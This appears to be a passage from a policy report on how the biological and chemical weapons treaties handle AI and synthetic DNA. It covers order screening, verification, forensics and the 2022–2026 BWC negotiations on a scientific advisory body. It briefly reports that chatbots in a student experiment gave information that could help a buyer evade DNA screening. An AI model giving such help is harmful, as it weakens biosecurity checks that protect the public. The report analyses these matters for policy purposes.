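Both countries belong to the BWC. Article I does not ban the gene, because its purpose is peaceful. Article III forbids the German side from helping anyone acquire a biological weapon, which gives the authorities a reason to examine the order. Article X gives them a reason to approve it, since diagnosis is one of the peaceful uses the treaty encourages. Article IV requires both governments to have laws against misusing such material, and the 2004 Security Council resolution also requires them to maintain export controls.

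The practical decision falls under EU and German law. The EU's dual-use regulation covers whole pathogens and certain genetic elements, including genes specific to listed viruses. The company therefore needs a licence from the German export control office, which can ask who the customer is and what the gene is for. If the gene were not on the list, the company would normally need no licence, but a catch-all clause in the regulation lets the office require one if it suspects a link to biological or chemical weapons.

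A gene for a toxin would also raise questions under the CWC. Ricin is on the convention's schedules, but DNA that encodes ricin is not itself poisonous. The convention would clearly apply once someone used the gene to produce the toxin. Whether the DNA already counts as a precursor is open to argument, because the CWC defines precursors as chemical reactants, and DNA serves as a template.

A newly designed gene would be harder to deal with because it would not be on any list. The office would need another reason for suspicion, such as an implausible customer. If the Kenyan laboratory used a cloud laboratory in Germany instead, the gene might never cross a border. The customer would send instructions and receive data, and officials would have to decide whether that counted as a controlled transfer of technology.

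Besides the laws that affect the order, the company may follow an industry code, and the Kenyan scientists may have their own professional rules. *Chemical and Biological Weapons*, edited by de Vries (2026), examines how international, domestic and professional norms together support the two bans.

### The state of order screening

Many DNA companies screen orders before shipping by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer is genuine. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry association, have followed a common protocol since 2009, but most countries do not require screening by law. A company that skips it saves money and can deliver faster, which puts careful competitors at a disadvantage.

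In 2024 the US government made screening a condition for purchases with federal research money. An executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace these rules, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with biosecurity duties for companies that sell sensitive biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA.

Tests have found weaknesses in company practice and in screening software. In an FBI-approved exercise that American researchers made public in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material that their checks should have stopped. A team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that four screening programs at first missed many computer-designed variants of dangerous proteins. After an update, the programs caught on average 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. The team ran the test entirely on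 computers, so the results do not show how many of the missed variants would have been harmful.

Software with a high detection rate can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and its software wrongly flags one harmless order in a hundred. Its staff would have to examine about 1,000 harmless orders to find the ten. Companies therefore need people who can judge a customer's explanation, and these people cost more than the software.

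CBWNet does not appear to have taken a position on whether screening should be compulsory. In the lecture, Jeremias says that AI could improve screening, but that chatbots in the student experiment gave information that could help a buyer avoid it. He does not say whether the law should require screening. The Trieste participants saw screening as a possible benefit of AI, but warned that such tools are difficult to validate and explain.

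### The case for an AI convention

Jeremias looked beyond the BWC and the CWC for several reasons. AI is neither a biological nor a chemical technology, and most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. It also develops much faster than states regulate, and he thought states had not yet identified which areas to regulate or how. BWC members were already preparing for difficult negotiations on verification and scientific advice.

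He found little to build on elsewhere. He thought the EU's AI Act came out of data protection law and had little to do with security, although it lists chemical and biological dangers among possible "systemic risks". He also cited President Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers of risky AI systems to share safety test information with the government. In Trieste he had called both measures unspecific.

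President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, after the lecture, but the EU's rules have become stronger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

Jeremias's argument about speed also counts against a convention. States would need years to negotiate one, while AI models change every few months. The 2001 collapse of the BWC protocol talks and the fate of the framework convention that Kelle and his co-authors proposed in 2008 suggest that states might never finish. Developing countries would probably demand access to AI in return for accepting limits, as they have done with chemistry and biology.

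A multilateral AI convention already exists. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in September 2024, two months before the lecture. It excludes national defence and does not require its parties to apply it to activities that protect national security. A convention that helped against biological and chemical weapons would have to cover at least some of these activities.

It is also unclear how much a convention would add. The general purpose criterion already bans biological and chemical weapons made with AI. The main gap is in the duties of AI developers, and the few countries where the leading developers are based could close much of it through their own laws. This would be quicker than a worldwide treaty, but other states would have no say in the rules and no assurance that they would last.

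These objections weaken the proposed remedy more than they weaken Jeremias's doubts about the existing treaties. The BWC has no organisation that could test a model. The OPCW is better equipped, and a temporary group of its scientific advisers has published a report on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, OPCW inspectors deal with chemicals and the plants that make them, and their routine work does not cover software companies.

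### Technology as a help to the treaties

AI could also help states check whether others are complying. Jeremias divides these uses into checks before a suspected breach (ex ante) and after one (ex post). Before a suspected breach, software could watch for unusual outbreaks, predict how a virus might mutate, or search satellite images and other open sources for signs of prohibited work. It could also help governments compile their BWC declarations and compare them with other information.

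Jeremias asked whether the declarations themselves should cover the new technologies. If a country had to declare the automated laboratories or AI tools it used in biodefence research, for example, other states would have a better picture of that research. But many BWC members file no declaration, and a longer form might discourage more of them. Software that helped fill in the form would reduce the work, but it would not make a reluctant government more open.

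SIPRI (2026) goes further than Jeremias by suggesting that AI and distributed ledgers (shared digital records that are hard to alter unnoticed) could help with laboratory oversight, export controls and reporting. Laboratories increasingly keep digital records, which makes more detailed information available. SIPRI also proposes using international assistance to support responsible and fair adoption of these tools. SIPRI (2025) describes three ways export control authorities could use them.

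After an alleged attack, investigators need to establish what happened and, if possible, who did it. *Chemical and microbiological forensics in investigations of alleged uses* (Trapp 2023), CBWNet's fourth working paper, is a preliminary analysis of the scientific methods for this. According to the OPCW's *TWG on Chemical Forensics End of Mandate Report* (2026), chemical forensics goes beyond identifying the poison and combines laboratory analysis with comparison samples and information about the case. Impurities, for example, can show how someone made the poison. In 2017 UN and OPCW investigators found that sarin used in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun contained marker chemicals that matched a precursor from the government's former stockpile.

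Biological evidence is harder to use in this way because organisms reproduce and change. Jeremias cites a 2020 model by Alley and colleagues that predicts which laboratory engineered a piece of DNA. It identified the correct laboratory from more than 1,300 about 70 percent of the time. Its predictions could give investigators a lead, but they are too unreliable to support an accusation against a state. The training data also came from laboratories that had shared their DNA openly, which a secret weapons programme would not do.

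Good forensic methods are of little use unless someone has the authority and staff to apply them. The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism is the arrangement for investigating alleged use of biological weapons. Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024) discuss how to strengthen it in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, a report based partly on CBWNet research. For chemical weapons, Kelle firmly recommended in *The CWC at 25* that the OPCW make the work of its attribution team part of its regular programme.

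VERIBIO, a separately funded research group in Hamburg, focuses on checks before a breach. Jeremias has led it since October 2024, according to the University of Hamburg. Jeremias wrote in an earlier article, *Die Regelung biosicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, that the inspection system that failed in 2001 would probably have strengthened the ban, and that no new attempt was in sight. BWC members have since resumed talks on verification.

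The group's scientists are developing a method to detect weapons-related activity in industrial bioprocesses during development or production. According to ZNF, the method draws on bioprocess engineering and bioinformatics and is meant to give early warning without exposing trade secrets. Data detailed enough to reveal a prohibited product might also reveal how a company makes a legitimate one, so VERIBIO consults industry on the design. Its partners include the trade association BIO Deutschland and the German armed forces' microbiology institute.

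Even if a method worked, states would have to permit its use. The CWC has had industry inspections from the start, but their number has remained at 241 a year since 2014, and Kelle expects considerable political opposition to any increase. BWC members would first have to agree to have inspections.

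## The case for regular scientific review, 2022 to 2026

The OPCW has a standing board of scientists who advise it on what new research means for the CWC. BWC members have discussed something similar since 1980, but still had no such body when the last scheduled session of their current talks opened on 7 December 2026. CBWNet's researchers want better scientific information for both treaties, but the detailed proposals for the BWC came from governments, UN researchers and science academies.

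### How the OPCW gets its advice

The CWC itself provides for the Scientific Advisory Board. The OPCW's Director-General appoints members for their expertise, in consultation with the member states. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the 25 members serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms, with an informal balance of regions and genders. They assess how new science affects the way the treaty works and advise the Director-General, who passes the advice on to states. The board cannot change the schedules or order an inspection.

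When a subject needs specialists, the OPCW's Director-General can set up a temporary working group that includes outside experts. Such groups produced the OPCW's recent work on toxins, chemical forensics and AI.

The arrangement is cheap. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) puts the cost of a board meeting at $45,000. The OPCW pays for ordinary sessions from its regular budget, and a voluntary fund supports workshops. Before each of the first three CWC review conferences, the board held workshops with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry to consult a wider circle of chemists. The OPCW has also offered diplomats lectures on relevant science, often with a hands-on part.

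A board of this kind depends on what governments and scientists disclose. In its report for the 2013 review conference, the board said it had too little information to comment on the existence or properties of Novichok agents, one of which was used in Britain five years later.

### Scientific review under the BWC

Article XII of the BWC requires review conferences to take account of new scientific and technological developments. In the years before 2022, members also held annual expert meetings on science and submitted working papers to them. Revill and colleagues list complaints about these meetings that the InterAcademy Partnership had collected by 2016, including that states fixed the topics up to five years ahead, non-specialists took up much of the discussion, invited scientists often described their research without explaining what it meant for the treaty, and specific questions from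 states went unanswered.

Proposals to improve scientific review are almost as old as the treaty. Argentina suggested periodic evaluations of science in 1980, the Soviet Union and two allies proposed a group of scientific experts in 1986, and the European Union called for an advisory panel in 2001. Germany, with the Netherlands and Sweden, proposed an expert forum in 2019, three years before CBWNet began.

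Kelle's 2023 article on the CWC, which the network did not fund, counts monitoring science among that convention's norms, along with the bans on developing, producing and using chemical weapons. He does not develop the point into a plan for the BWC, but if monitoring is a norm there too, members who let it lapse are neglecting a shared duty, even if nobody has built a weapon. Article XII of the BWC supports this reading because it obliges members to look at science when they review the treaty.

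Jeremias has come closest to arguing for a scientific advisory body for the BWC. He said in Ankara that the treaties need up-to-date information on technology, and he told a meeting in Trieste in February 2024 that such a body could strengthen the BWC's confidence-building measures. It could, for instance, advise states on which new kinds of laboratory the annual declarations should cover. CBWNet does not appear to have published a design for one.

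### Three models and their costs

The 2021 study by Revill and colleagues remains the fullest comparison of possible designs for a review mechanism. UNIDIR carried it out jointly with the German government and the Implementation Support Unit, the BWC's small secretariat in Geneva. The researchers examined 20 advisory bodies in other fields, interviewed 19 experts and surveyed BWC members. Of the treaty's 183 members at the time, 42 replied, and 39 of those considered a review mechanism "important" or "essential". States that cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply.

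Respondents were most clearly divided over membership. Twenty-three preferred a body with limited membership and 12 preferred one open to all. The study based two models on these preferences and added a third that combines them.

| Model | Who takes part | Estimated cost per year | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 20 to 30 experts whom states nominate, meeting twice a year | $405,090 | Most states have no seat, and a small group lacks specialists for new topics |
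| Open-ended | One or two experts from any interested state, meeting once a year | $319,030 | Large meetings take more organising, and many participants may know little about the treaty |
| Hybrid | An open meeting, followed by a committee of 20 experts | $399,873 | Two stages require more organisation and more time |

All three estimates exclude interpretation and include $188,580 for one additional official in Geneva, which is about half the cost or more in each case. The open-ended model is cheapest partly because most states would pay for their own experts, with sponsorship for only 20 people from poorer countries. A poor country without sponsorship might therefore be unable to afford to attend, even though it had the right to. If members shared the cost in proportion to their usual contributions, many would pay less than $100 a year.

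Respondents still disagreed about funding. Half of the 40 that answered the question wanted to combine obligatory and voluntary contributions, while ten wanted voluntary contributions only. Interviewees from other advisory bodies warned that voluntary funding makes long-term planning difficult. It could also give donors influence over which subjects the experts study.

States also have to decide who chooses the questions. If a review conference sets the topics every five years, all members have a say, but the experts may be working from an outdated list. If the experts choose the topics, they can react faster, but governments may suspect them of pursuing the interests of a few countries. In the study's limited model, the review conference sets the main topics and a small group of officials can add others between conferences. In the open-ended model, individual states could submit questions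 at any time.

Thirty-two of the 42 respondents wanted the body to make recommendations as well as summarise the science. Revill and colleagues caution that scientists may not know enough about the treaty's politics to recommend policy, and that it is unclear how states would use such advice. However, a body can make recommendations without making decisions, as the OPCW's board does.

### The trial in Trieste

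The InterAcademy Partnership and the US National Academies tested the hybrid model with a simulation about AI. An online meeting on 14 November 2023 represented the open body, with two identical sessions to suit different time zones. A smaller group met in Trieste on 27 and 28 February 2024 to represent the expert committee.

The organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste and 20 observers to join online. Participants took the roles of chair, vice-chairs, rapporteurs, science adviser and support staff, and wore name tags that did not show their countries. Jeremias, whom the organisers listed under the University of Hamburg, and two other researchers gave briefings. The participants then split into two groups to discuss benefits and risks. The science adviser drafted a report overnight, which the participants revised and informally endorsed.

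Meeting participants identified AI-assisted protein design as immediately relevant to the BWC and thought a temporary group of virologists, biochemists and AI specialists could examine it further. They also suggested giving BWC members a plain introduction to AI, covering what the tools can do and what it takes to turn a digital design into a physical product. The InterAcademy Partnership noted that, at the time, nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Participants did not try to agree on recommendations.

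In the InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), the organisers assess their own exercise. They conclude that it offers "compelling evidence" that a two-stage body is feasible and useful, and that the hybrid is more than a political compromise.

The exercise supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. It showed that scientists from many countries can discuss a difficult subject and produce a joint text in two days. But the organisers picked the participants, mainly for their scientific credentials, whereas governments would nominate the members of a real body. The online meeting, though described as "open", was also by invitation only. The participants avoided making recommendations, which governments are most likely to fight over. It is also hard to tell what the second stage added, because the organisers did not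 run a single-stage body for comparison, and they acknowledge in their technical report that the small groups in Trieste raised many of the same issues as the online meeting.

### From the 2022 mandate to the 2025 draft

The talks began in 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group open to all members and gave it seven subjects, from scientific developments to verification. The conference also decided to develop two new mechanisms, one to review science and advise states, and the other to support peaceful cooperation under Article X. Neither could start work until the group had made recommendations. The group had 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, made decisions by consensus and was to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

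The fifth session, from 2 to 13 December 2024, ended without agreement on setting up the mechanisms. During 2025 the talks moved from general ideas to the wording of a report. The chair circulated a full draft on 1 October.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) adopts the hybrid model. Every member state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would use the group's review to write findings and recommendations, and would meet twice a year for three days. Members of both would serve as individuals. Under the draft, the mechanism would be advisory and have no authority over policy. Its mandate would expire unless the next review conference renewed it.

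If states wanted advice on AI-designed proteins, the review conference would first have to agree by consensus on a broad theme covering such proteins. An annual meeting of member states in December could then assign the specific question. The Review Group would normally meet within 90 days and the committee later in the year, so that the advice would reach the following December's meeting. That would be much faster than waiting for a review conference, but still slow compared with AI development.

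A temporary working group of up to 15 people could study the question in more depth. States would have to approve the group through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if no state objects by a deadline, so one government could block a study. At the OPCW, the Director-General can set up such a group, but the BWC has no comparable official.

The experts would also work by consensus, but their reports would include minority views. Without those views, the consensus rule could reduce the advice to the few points nobody disputes. At a UNIDIR event in August 2026, speakers with experience of other advisory bodies said openly recorded disagreement was legitimate and often more useful.

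Obligatory contributions would cover the regular meetings, the committee members' participation costs and three new staff posts to support the mechanism. Based on UNIDIR's 2021 estimate for one official, three would cost about $566,000 a year, more than its total for any of the three models. At least on staffing, the draft is more ambitious than the options states were considering before 2022.

The Working Group did not adopt the report in December 2025. SIPRI attributes this to procedural deadlock, which also dominated that year's annual meeting of member states.

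### The 2026 sessions

The group met again in February 2026, using days originally meant for August. By then the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, was marking draft text green if delegations had agreed it in formal session and yellow if they had agreed it only informally. Guthrie (2026), who writes daily reports on BWC meetings, described the February session as a move from yellow to green.

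His reports on the next session, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), cover 17 to 21 August. On the first day, several delegations refused to confirm text they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer sent them home early to consider whether they wanted "to be serious". The pace improved the next day, and on 19 August small groups began work on separate issues, including one on science that Pakistan led. Some small delegations complained privately that they could not follow all the groups because they often had only one person available.

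Delegations in the science group agreed that the Review Group would report to states every year and that each review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. They also agreed on the paragraph about the Review Group's topics, on time limits for temporary working groups, and on how to fill vacancies on the Reporting Committee.

Other questions remained open when the session ended. Only the United States did not accept proposed wording on geographical and gender balance in choosing experts. Delegations had not decided what should happen if an expert concealed a conflict of interest, or whether the government that nominated the expert would share the blame. Meyer had also postponed two larger disputes over where the new bodies would need consensus and how much the annual meeting of member states should direct them.

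By the end of August, 93.5 percent of the whole draft was green or yellow. This percentage was a poor measure of how close a deal was, because the remaining text contained some of the hardest disputes. Even the green passages were provisional, since delegations could withdraw their agreement if the report as a whole failed.

On 20 and 21 August, UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held two discussions alongside the session. The first compared existing advisory bodies. Speakers agreed that a BWC mechanism should only advise, and stressed that diplomats need short, accessible briefs. The second covered practical tools, including Jeremias's VERIBIO project, whose researchers are using AI to learn the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process. A deviation from it might reveal that someone has replaced the strain with one that makes a harmful agent. UNIDIR describes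 this work as early-stage research.

### Why science review depends on other measures

Few governments oppose scientific review as such. Iran and Russia objected to the draft in recent sessions, yet both had submitted papers on scientific review in 2016. Russia proposed an advisory committee much like the limited model, and Iran wanted reviews to encourage technology sharing.

Agreement is difficult because states want different things in return. In the 2021 survey, 16 of 17 respondents from the Non-Aligned Movement and other states wanted a science body to deal with international cooperation, compared with 7 of 16 from the Western Group. The few states that saw little need for a science body objected that the BWC had no verification, or wanted a mechanism for Article X first. Revill and colleagues concluded that scientific review was unlikely to win consensus in 2022 except as part of a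 wider package.

In August 2026, delegations wrote the package into the text by rearranging paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would mirror each other. A dispute about one can therefore hold up the other. For example, the United States objected to letting donors other than member states pay into the cooperation fund. The Netherlands wanted the European Union to be able to contribute and said that it was unlikely to give money itself otherwise. This dispute could delay the scientific review body, even though it has nothing to do with how scientists assess new technology. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* also describes transfer controls as deeply contested, despite measurable progress on the science mechanism.

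There are better reasons for linking some of the measures. Inspectors would need current scientific advice, and a country with little biotechnology might fear that a review of risks would lead to new export restrictions without bringing it any benefits. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, treats institutions, verification and scientific review as three parts of the same task. But a science body could start work before states agreed on inspections, and the OPCW's experience suggests such a body could be useful well beyond verification.

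Guthrie reports that some individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would be better if the talks fail. He suggests the Geneva Protocol, where scientific advice could support investigations of alleged use. The protocol has no equivalent of the BWC's Article X, so states would not have to balance a science mechanism against a cooperation mechanism. But it bans only use, so advice under it might not extend to the research and production that the BWC covers.

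### The position in December 2026

The Working Group began its tenth session on 7 December and had until the session's scheduled end on 11 December to finish the report. In a video message on the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the convention still lacked a permanent body to assess science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

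The annual meeting of member states, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, is to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Even a complete report from the Working Group would only be a recommendation to that conference. Meyer wanted the conference to be able to put some measures into effect at once, since they might otherwise have to wait until the next one in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement.

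There is no evidence that CBWNet influenced these negotiations. Germany was promoting an expert forum before the network existed, and UNIDIR had described the hybrid model by 2021. The daily reports on the August session do not mention CBWNet. Jeremias contributed to the Trieste exercise, and his VERIBIO project featured in the August discussions, but neither was CBWNet work. German diplomats may have read the network's papers without citing them, although nothing in the October 2025 draft appears to come from a CBWNet proposal.
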